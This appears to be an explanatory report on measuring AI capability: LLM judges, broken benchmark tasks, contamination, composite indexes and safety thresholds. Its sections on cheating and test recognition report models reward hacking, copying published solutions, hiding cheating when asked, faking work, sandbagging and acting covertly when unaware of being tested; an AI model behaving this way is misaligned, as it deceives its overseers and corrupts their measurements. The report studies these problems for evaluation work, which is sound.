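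### Replacing the human graders on the Remote Labor Index

On the Remote Labor Index, people compare an agent's version of each of 240 freelance projects with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety tried using another agent as the judge. This judge opened both versions in real applications, inspected them as a client would and decided whether the work was acceptable. The Center calibrated the judge on four earlier models by setting one threshold so that it accepted about as much of their work as people had, then used it to grade two newer models.

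| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3× |

With other reasonable thresholds, the judge overestimated Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and the Center considers it useful for tracking relative progress. But people had rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted. People also accepted a third more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while the judge accepted only 5% more, which hid most of the difference between the two new models.

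Dividing the judge's scores by a fixed number would not correct them, because the judge overestimated some models more than others. The calibration was also weaker than it looks because it matched only a total, and a judge can reach the right total while accepting the wrong projects.

According to the Center, grading such a project takes the same skills as doing it. The grader has to open a 3D model or a video project in professional software, use the software competently and notice what a client would notice. Agents are weakest at this kind of computer use, so the judge tends to miss the same faults as the agent it grades, including ones like GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture.

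This may also explain why the judge failed only on the newer models. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center recalls that a year earlier basically everything the agents produced was "complete garbage". A judge needs little skill to reject work that bad, but as the work improves, more of its faults are hard to see.

### When an LLM judge is good enough

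LLM judges do best when they are given specific criteria to check. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge given notes listing each task's subgoals agreed with a human grader at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Judgments of overall quality are much less reliable. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI. The LLM judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means odds of about 280,000 to one that the judge would prefer a GPT-5.2 review to a human one. The judge did moderately well when it only had to assess whether a review covered the expected papers.

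*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found better agreement between its judge and experts on research reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other, and matched the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs. But AI systems wrote all of the reports, so the test could not detect a preference for AI writing over human writing. With only ten pairs, the judge's true agreement with individual experts could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

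A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, for example if it always prefers the longer answer. Norman and colleagues found in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) that judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts more than 95% of the time but were still systematically biased.

### What a panel of judges adds

Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase with panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because judges may favour work from their own model family. A single judge drawn from the panel decides each verdict, and the same judge always handles a given rubric criterion so that results stay comparable. This spreads any favouritism across three companies but does not make individual verdicts more reliable. Models from other companies, such as DeepSeek, could still be at a disadvantage because no judge comes from their model family.

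Voting would help less than one might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

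where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Three would be worth 1.7, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best judge was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Unanimous agreement is therefore not a good reason to skip the human check.

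Using different models as judges helps a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39 when they differed only in their random training seed, and 0.24 on average when they were different models. But the paper's ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

Evaluators also replace their judges as better models appear. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis changed the judge on three tests and updated τ³-Banking in the same release. Most models moved by less than a point on its index, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Evaluators should therefore name the judge when they publish a score, and regrade older models after a change.

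### Defective tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created 18 months earlier by having engineers remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

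OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was that the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not in the task description. One description concerns a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests check the fixes for three.

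Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable, an agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% would have had almost no room to improve. Defective tasks cause a larger share of failures as models get better. If 5% of the tasks reject every correct solution, they cause a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, and half the failures of one that scores 90%.

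OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Decoder describes one in which the instructions call for one space but the hidden test requires two. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was instead that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

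Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, set out to repair the test by changing 391 tasks and removing 89, leaving 642. Of those 480 changed or removed tasks, 403 had a defect that could make correct work fail, and 56 had one that made the task too easy. More than half of the 403 had faults in the grading scripts or the test environment, some of which would have spoiled only an occasional run.

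Their method for checking a rewritten task is worth copying. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution, tried to solve the task from the new text alone. The repair counted only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that an automated audit had flagged, about two hours per task, compared with the 40 hours it takes to write a new task for FrontierCode.

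On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and the weakest of the eleven systems tested solves 87.2%. Much of the apparent room for improvement came from faulty grading. The test now separates weaker systems but not the leading ones, although the eleven systems still range from 52.9% to 98.0% on a subset of 51 hard tasks. Some evaluators keep using a defective test but run only its sound tasks. Epoch AI labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark and reports results on the 484 tasks it has validated on its own equipment.

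### Contamination

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that the answers were in models' training data. The tasks come from public software projects, whose code many AI developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task, looking for details a model could know only from its training data. For some tasks, all three reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the description.

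GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task test, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

A private test set protects best if its tasks are newly written, but the protection weakens with use. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there but can keep the answers. The terms of service should therefore rule out storing the questions or training on them.

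Makers of public tests can add a canary string, a unique run of random characters, to every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can recite the string, the test was probably in its training data. The method depends on developers running the search, and it misses copies and online discussions that leave the string out. It could not have protected SWE-bench, whose answers were public before the test existed. OpenAI also recommends putting passwords on published files, which keeps out programs that collect text from the web.

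Comparing a model's scores on a public set and a private set of similar difficulty shows how much contamination affects its results. Suppose a model scores 70% on 200 public tasks and 55% on 200 private ones. The standard error of the gap is about 5 points, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the model has benefited from seeing the public tasks or the two sets are not equally hard. Testing a model released before the public set appeared can help distinguish between these explanations.

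### Cheating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The agent passes the check without doing the task, which researchers also call reward hacking. Every model AISI examined in its security tests sometimes tried to cheat. The more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than the others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods, not just ability, affect how much a model cheats.

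Asking the agent afterwards isn't enough, because the models did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too.

Reward-hacking rates differ widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

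Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training, when developers reward them for passing checks that they can pass without doing the work. It argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero. An agent that cheated at 0.8% of opportunities and met 50 opportunities a day would cheat about twice in five days.

A cheating rate depends heavily on the test that produced it. On CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in autumn 2026, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. IT Brew reports 39% for the next-lowest model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% to 78% for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Anthropic's models cheated much less than Grok on both tests, which is more useful to a buyer than either percentage. Mazeika says that instructions as plain as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so a tester should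 publish the instructions along with the rate.

Cheating can greatly inflate a capability score. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When they cut off access to those solutions, the model solved only 237 of the 351 tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task test.

The way an evaluator scores cheated runs also affects the result. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, succeeds honestly in 50, passes by cheating in 10 and fails in 40. Its score is 60% if the cheated passes count as successes, 50% if they count as failures and 56% if the evaluator leaves them out. Counting them as failures is safest for a buyer, who gets no finished work from them. For a safety team, 50% could understate what the agent can do, because it might have been able to do the cheated tasks honestly.

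### Models that recognise a test

A score is also hard to interpret if the model behaves differently because it has noticed the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test runs and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

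This shows that models can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour. The measurement is also sensitive to which model wrote the conversations. All the models judged conversations written by Claude more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini, which could change the rankings until Li and colleagues corrected for it.

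A model that recognises it is being tested could score higher or lower as a result. It might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might treat the exercise as a game and look for a shortcut. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives the example of a model that recognises a benchmark and looks up the answers online, so that its score partly measures web research. The best evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from tests of conduct rather than ability. The same paper describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning.

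For a buyer, the effect of a model recognizing a test is probably small compared with the effect of the choice of harness on ability scores. A safety team has more reason to worry, because a model that underperforms on a security test could score below a threshold it should have crossed. Test makers can at least remove obvious cues that the model is being evaluated. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test in which agents repair faulty computer systems, keeps such cues out of its instructions.

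### Four checks before trusting a score

The two automatic checks should come first, because they are cheap and quickly expose a broken grader.

1. **Run a reference solution.** A known correct answer to every task should score 100%. Any task it fails has a broken grader, a missing file or a wrong answer key. Dan and colleagues required this of all 642 tasks in their repaired set.
2. **Run an agent that does nothing.** It should score zero. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent that returned empty replies scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Many of those tasks are requests that the airline must refuse, so leaving the records untouched counts as success. Requiring a message that explains the refusal would close the gap.
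3. **Read transcripts.** People should read failures that several strong agents share, which often point to a defective task, and successes on tasks that defeated every other agent, which may point to a shortcut or a remembered answer. The team behind *HealthAgentBench* (2026) does this with several agents before admitting a task, and redesigns any task with an unintended shortcut or more than one defensible answer. A language model can help to search the transcripts, but AISI treats its own automated monitor's count of cheating attempts as a minimum and reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result.
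4. **Have people regrade a sample.** The graders should not see the judge's verdicts, and two people should grade some of the same items, to show how often people disagree. If 60 randomly chosen verdicts hold up without exception, the judge's error rate is probably below 5%.

When most agents fail most tasks, a random sample contains few successes, so it is better to regrade the judge's acceptances and rejections separately. Suppose a judge accepts 45 of 240 projects, a score of 18.8%. People regrade all 45 and find that 18 deserved to pass. They also regrade 39 of the 195 rejected projects, chosen at random, and find one that deserved to pass. Because they checked a fifth of the rejected projects, that one represents about five. The corrected total is about 23 projects, or 9.6%, after 84 human reviews instead of 240.

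The correction for wrongly rejected projects rests on a single case, though. Because the sample of 39 contained one success, the 195 rejected projects could contain as few as one or as many as about 26, so the score could be anywhere between 8% and 18%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the rejected projects, so the evaluator should have experts check more of them next.

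## Combining many scores into an index or a profile

Even sound scores can be in different units. AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, FrontierCode a percentage with partial credit, and AA-Omniscience two percentages that can move in opposite directions. Evaluators can combine the scores into one index, either with weights they choose or with item response theory, which estimates from the data how informative each test is. They can also publish several numbers as a profile.

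### A weighted average of nine tests

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%. Percentages go in as they are. For AA-Briefcase, the firm first turns rubric results into wins and losses between models, so that they can join the judges' comparisons in one Elo rating. It then converts the rating:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

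Ratings below 500 count as 0% and ratings above 2,500 as 100%. The firm sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to a rating of 1,000, which converts to 25%.

The table shows how to calculate the totals of two invented models. Model A's AA-Briefcase rating of 1,900 converts to 70%, and Model B's rating of 1,500 converts to 50%.

| Test | Weight | A's score | A's points | B's score | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
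| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 70 | 10.5 | 50 | 7.5 |
| AutomationBench | 5% | 70 | 3.5 | 60 | 3.0 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 30 | 1.5 | 40 | 2.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 50 | 7.5 | 40 | 6.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 60 | 6.0 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 50 | 7.5 | 60 | 9.0 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 4.0 | 60 | 6.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 70 | 7.0 | 60 | 6.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, 100 minus hallucination rate | 5% | 30 | 1.5 | 90 | 4.5 |
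| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 60 | 6.0 | 70 | 7.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 55.0 | | 56.0 |

With equal weights, B leads A by 56 to 55, but the order depends on the weights. A averages 62 in knowledge work, 54 in coding, 46 in science and 58 in general knowledge, while B averages 50, 44, 60 and 70. Moving five percentage points of weight from science to knowledge work puts A ahead, 55.8 to 55.5. A firm that cares mostly about office work and programming might weight the categories 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%, which puts A ahead by 57.2 to 53.2. The main advantage of a weighted average is that anyone with the category scores can easily recalculate it with different weights.

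B's one-point lead would also be too small to trust if the models were real. If agents are about as consistent as Kimi K3 was on E-Bench, the limited number of tasks gives the total a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, not counting any error in the AA-Briefcase rating. Most of that standard error comes from Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, which have only 70 and 40 tasks but together carry a quarter of the weight.

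A test's influence on an index depends on both its stated weight and how far apart the models score. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Kimi K3 by 27.8 points on FrontierCode 2.0, which is worth 4.2 index points. GPT-6 Astra's seven-point lead over Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf would be worth about a third of a point. The scale used to convert Elo ratings also affects a test's influence. A 200-point lead on AA-Briefcase adds 1.5 index points. If Artificial Analysis had spread the scale over 1,000 rating points instead of 2,000, the same lead would add 3 points, as if the test's weight had doubled.

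An average also lets a strength make up for a weakness. The largest difference in the table is between A's hallucination rate of 70% and B's rate of 10%, yet it lowers A's total by only 3 points relative to B, and A's better AA-Briefcase rating fully makes up for that. A law firm might refuse to use A whatever its total, so it would do better to set a maximum hallucination rate first and rank only the models that meet it.

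Astra's scores on FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench, as reported in autumn 2026, account for about 17 points of its published total of 57. The other five tests carry 65% of the weight and account for the remaining 40 points, so Astra averages about 61 on them. For a buyer who wants a programming agent or an office assistant, most of the total therefore comes from tests of other abilities.

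Missing results can distort any weighted average. If A had never taken CritPt and the evaluator rescaled the other weights, A's total would rise from 55 to 56.7, past B's, because A had skipped one of its worst tests. The fair choices are to wait for the result or to compare both models on the eight tests they share.

### One scale for models that took different tests

Waiting for complete results isn't possible over several years, since hardly anyone runs the newest models on the oldest tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with the statistical method that Sharma and colleagues applied to single exam questions, except that each benchmark counts as one item. Epoch AI gives the formula:

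expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point.

Epoch gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML's is 0.08, and the slope for ARC-AGI, an abstract puzzle benchmark that preceded ARC-AGI-3, is 0.21. The table shows the expected scores of four models. On the same scale as the difficulties, GPT-5 is at 150, and Globaia, using Epoch's data, puts the best model in a recent chart at 174.

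| Capability (ECI) | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 154 | 67% | 86% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

When a model's index score rises from 150 to 154, its ARC-AGI score rises by 13 or 14 points, but from 170 to 174 it rises by only about a third of a point. WeirdML separates models less well than ARC-AGI over the first interval, but its score still rises by 3 points over the second. If both tests are equally noisy, ARC-AGI gives more information about models with index scores between roughly 128 and 163, and WeirdML gives more about models outside that range.

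A small drop in score therefore changes the capability estimate far more on a steep test once models are past its difficulty level. Suppose a model with a true capability of 170 scores one percentage point below what the formula predicts. Its estimated capability would be 169 from WeirdML alone and 165 from ARC-AGI alone. At 150, the same drop on ARC-AGI would lower the estimate by only a quarter of a point.

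Epoch guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. On ARC-AGI, models with an index value between about 135 and 156 score in that range. On WeirdML, models between about 118 and 173 do. A model at 174 would be expected to score above 90% on both tests, so neither would count towards its four, and Epoch would need harder tests to place it.

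#### How tests link the models

Two models that share no test can be compared through a third model that took both tests. Suppose an old exam and a new exam each have a slope of 0.1. A 2023 model scores 27% on the old exam, which puts it 10 points below that exam's difficulty. A 2024 model scores 50% on the old exam, which puts it level with that exam's difficulty, and 27% on the new one, so the new exam is 10 points harder. A 2026 model has taken only the new exam and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above that exam's difficulty. The three 10-point gaps add up to a 30-point lead for the 2026 model over the 2023 model.

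The 2024 model is the weak point because the whole comparison depends on it. If its 27% was bad luck and it would normally score 35%, the gap between the exams shrinks to about 6 points and the total to 26. With real data the slopes are also unknown, and Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. For each model, it publishes the average of the plausible values with a 90% interval. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. GPT-5 has no interval because it is one of the two models that fix the scale, and the other models' intervals describe their position relative to that pair.

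Putting scores on one scale helps researchers answer questions that no single benchmark could. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines the index with data on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and estimates that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls to about a sixth each year.

#### What the method assumes

The formula has one C per model, so it assumes that a single ability underlies every score. A model with a higher C should therefore do better on every test, apart from chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro came 31 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond but first on Terminal-Bench, and IRT treats this mismatch as noise. The assumption is a fair approximation for models released years apart but a poor one for two models released in the same month.

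Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand, but people still choose the benchmarks, which has much the same effect. If a third of the benchmarks are mathematics tests, mathematics will strongly influence every model's estimated capability. Epoch also leaves out tests that report Elo ratings, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. This excludes much recent workflow testing unless someone converts the ratings first, as Artificial Analysis does.

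Some scores in the index come from developers, who may report only flattering results. Epoch adds its own runs and independent leaderboards to offset this. It also warns that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may train harder for benchmarks, so the index could make these models look closer to the leading closed models than they are.

### Profiles and what extra dimensions cost

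The simplest profile is a list of category averages, such as 62, 54, 46 and 58 for Model A. It needs no further statistics and shows that A is better at office work and B at science. But category averages are noisier than the total. The science average covers only 110 tasks, so its standard error is nearly 4 points, about three times that of the whole index. B's 14-point lead in science is large enough to trust despite this noise, but a lead of 4 or 5 points would not be worth acting on.

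Epoch publishes sub-indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general ECI. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 performs as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. A model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a field to get a score on that field's sub-index. The mathematics and software indexes reuse tests from the general one, but the cybersecurity index adds many others, so a model can have a cybersecurity score without a general score. This suits specialised models such as GPT-6 Cyber, which may never be run on a broad set of tests.

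Sub-indexes require someone to sort the benchmarks into fields first. Researchers outside Epoch instead tried to infer the skills from the scores, using a statistical model finished around the start of September 2026. They gave up on a single scale because they wanted to include people as well as AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single scale would have to put people above those models for the first test and below them for the second.

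Their version gives each model, or group of people, four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four loadings, a₁ to a₄, which set how much each ability counts on that test. The expected score is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

where d is the bar that the weighted abilities have to clear and c is the score that guessing alone would earn, such as 25% on a test with four options. Adding up the abilities means that a strong skill can make up for a weak one, as in a weighted average. The researchers also tried a version in which a test requires every skill at once, but the calculation did not settle on an answer.

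They named the four abilities after the tests that depend on each one most purely.

| Ability | Tests that define it | Best models against people, around 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual puzzle test | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group of people, including committees of experts |
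| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, a test called GBAEval | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA | Unknown, since no leading model had taken the purest of these tests |

The last column quickly became outdated. GPT-6 Astra, released days later, nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, so the first row may already understate what the models can do. The science row shows how much the scale depends on its tests. Every model on that axis since 2023 ranked above the human groups, which reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do research.

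A fit with four abilities predicted held-out scores far better than a fit with one. Some of that improvement probably comes from including people, whose pattern of results a single scale can't reproduce, so it would be smaller for a table of AI models alone.

The extra abilities need much more data. Only 6% of the cells in the researchers' table of test-takers and benchmarks held a score, and the average test-taker had about six. With six scores per model, a dataset of 200 models and 50 benchmarks, about the size of the ECI's, would hold 1,200 scores. A one-ability fit has to estimate 200 capabilities and three numbers per benchmark (difficulty, slope and noise), or 350 in all. A four-ability fit has to estimate 800 abilities and six numbers per benchmark, or 1,100 in all, which leaves barely more than one score per unknown.

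The researchers' first attempts gave different axes on each run. They added the assumption that an expert is at least as good as a generalist on every skill, but the runs still split into two groups. All ten runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers also added a mild preference for each release in a model family to be somewhat better than the last. Even then, four of the ten placed the groups of people differently, and in those runs the best models still fell short of the average person on fluid intelligence. The assumptions are reasonable, but a profile that depends on them should not be used to settle close comparisons.

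An evaluator who wants a four-part profile without such help can borrow Epoch's rules of thumb. A sub-index needs at least two mid-range scores per skill, or eight tests for every model. Applying Epoch's four-score rule for a full index to each skill would take sixteen. Filling in missing scores is often cheaper than inventing new tests. Running the old question-answering tests on current models would cost little and settle whether the fourth ability still distinguishes between them.

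### Whether a ten-point step has a fixed size

Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The essay that compared steps on the ECI with steps in IQ rejects this claim and similar claims about every other scale of AI capability. Its argument deserves careful consideration because many people quote these numbers to say how fast AI is improving.

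Test results determine the order of models much more firmly than the distances between them. If one model beats another on nearly every test, any sensible method will rank it higher, but how much higher depends on the curve the method assumes between ability and score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a curve of the same shape for every benchmark, so going from 27% to 50% on any of them counts as the same amount of progress as going from 73% to 88%. Another shape might fit the scores about as well and give different distances. Without the assumption of a common shape, the data determine little more than the order.

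Suppose the best models of three successive years score 130, 140 and 155. The second step is 1.5 times the first, so progress seems to have sped up. If every 5 points corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon and the first model's horizon is 1 hour, the next two have horizons of 4 and 32 hours, and the second step is more than nine times the first. If each point above 140 counted as two thirds of a point, the two steps would be equal and there would be no acceleration. All three scales rank the models in the same order.

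The time horizon is measured in hours, which are real units, but treating capability as proportional to hours leads to odd conclusions. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice its estimate for Opus 4.5, so that one version would have brought more progress than the whole history of AI before it. The essay suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case the logarithm of the hours is a closer measure of ability.

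Its second concern is that benchmark makers aim new tests at the newest models. From 2024 they wrote many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers released reasoning models that were good at those things. Tests from 2024 on also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. The ECI may therefore have come to measure something closer to reasoning than to general capability during the months when it began rising faster, and METR's longer tasks may have had the same effect on its chart. If so, agreement between the two measures would not confirm either one.

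A scale can have a true unit if every test has the same slope, because each step then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every test. The ECI doesn't meet that condition, since ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Someone could build a set of tests with matching slopes, but the unit would still measure success on benchmark questions, and nobody knows how that converts into ability at work.

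Another reply is that the shape of the curve hardly changes the broad picture. The essay reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI values and their plain ranking. The ECI's steady climb also doesn't come from an assumption about dates, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a linear increase over time without giving its statistical model any information about time or compute. This is fair evidence that the scale is orderly but weaker evidence that its steps are equal, because test makers who make harder tests as models improve could also produce a straight line.

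The strongest reply is that many decisions need only the order. A buyer asks which model is better, and a regulator may ask whether a model is above a certain level. Epoch's sixfold estimate concerns the compute needed to reach the same capability, and two models that tie on one scale also tie on any scale that keeps the order. The statistical fit behind the estimate may still depend on the distances between scores, however. In Epoch's acceleration study, researchers judged curves by how well they predicted later scores. This is a practical test, because a scale that forecasts well is useful even if nobody can say what one point means.

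Claims about pace are especially easy to get wrong, because "twice as fast" compares two gains on the index. Anyone making such a claim should check it on tests whose mix stayed the same throughout. Where possible, they should also restate it in a quantity with its own unit, such as the expected score on a named test, the hours of work an agent can take over or the money it saves.

### Indexes in safety decisions

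One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which the policy treats as a "dramatic acceleration", according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. Anthropic looks for such a doubling with its internal version of the ECI, whose values are not comparable with Epoch's. It fits one line to the scores of its leading models up to a chosen release and another to the scores of later ones, then divides the second slope by the first.

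When Anthropic applied this test to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the answer depended on where it put the break.

| Break at | Slope before, in points a year | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

One ratio falls just below the threshold of two and the other far above it. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were only two months apart, so the slope of 67.4 points a year represents a gain of about 11 points. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the slope would have been about 45 and the ratio 2.9. A figure that depends this much on a launch date isn't enough on its own to support a safety decision.

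A steadier measure of a jump in an index is its distance from the old trend. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 is quoted as placing Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7 came out soon afterwards and was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists ordinary explanations for such a jump. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have caught up, or it may have used unusually large amounts of compute, a gain it couldn't repeat at the same rate.

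Later data strengthened the case that progress had sped up. METR investigated Anthropic with access to unreleased models and concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (interval about 1.3 to 3), according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step on an otherwise unchanged trend.

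The interval includes values above and below the threshold, and it covers only statistical error. It doesn't account for the possibility that a point at the top of the scale represents a larger or smaller difference than a point lower down. If a policy's trigger is a doubling and the best estimate is 1.9 with this much uncertainty, it is sensible to treat the threshold as reached, because the next model may be released before a more precise estimate is available.

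#### What a government evaluator measured instead

The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model, Mythos Preview, on one dangerous skill, cyberattack. It used a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, where a full attack takes 32 steps. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 in at least one of ten attempts. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need more than ten hours for a simulated corporate attack that the model solved.

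This result avoids the problem with intervals because it records only whether the model completed an attack, but it depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, so at least one success in ten could come from either an unreliable attacker or a fairly reliable one. Evaluators should therefore also publish the number of successes.

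#### A limit on loss or a limit on an index

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers could adopt common limits, and each could promise not to cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

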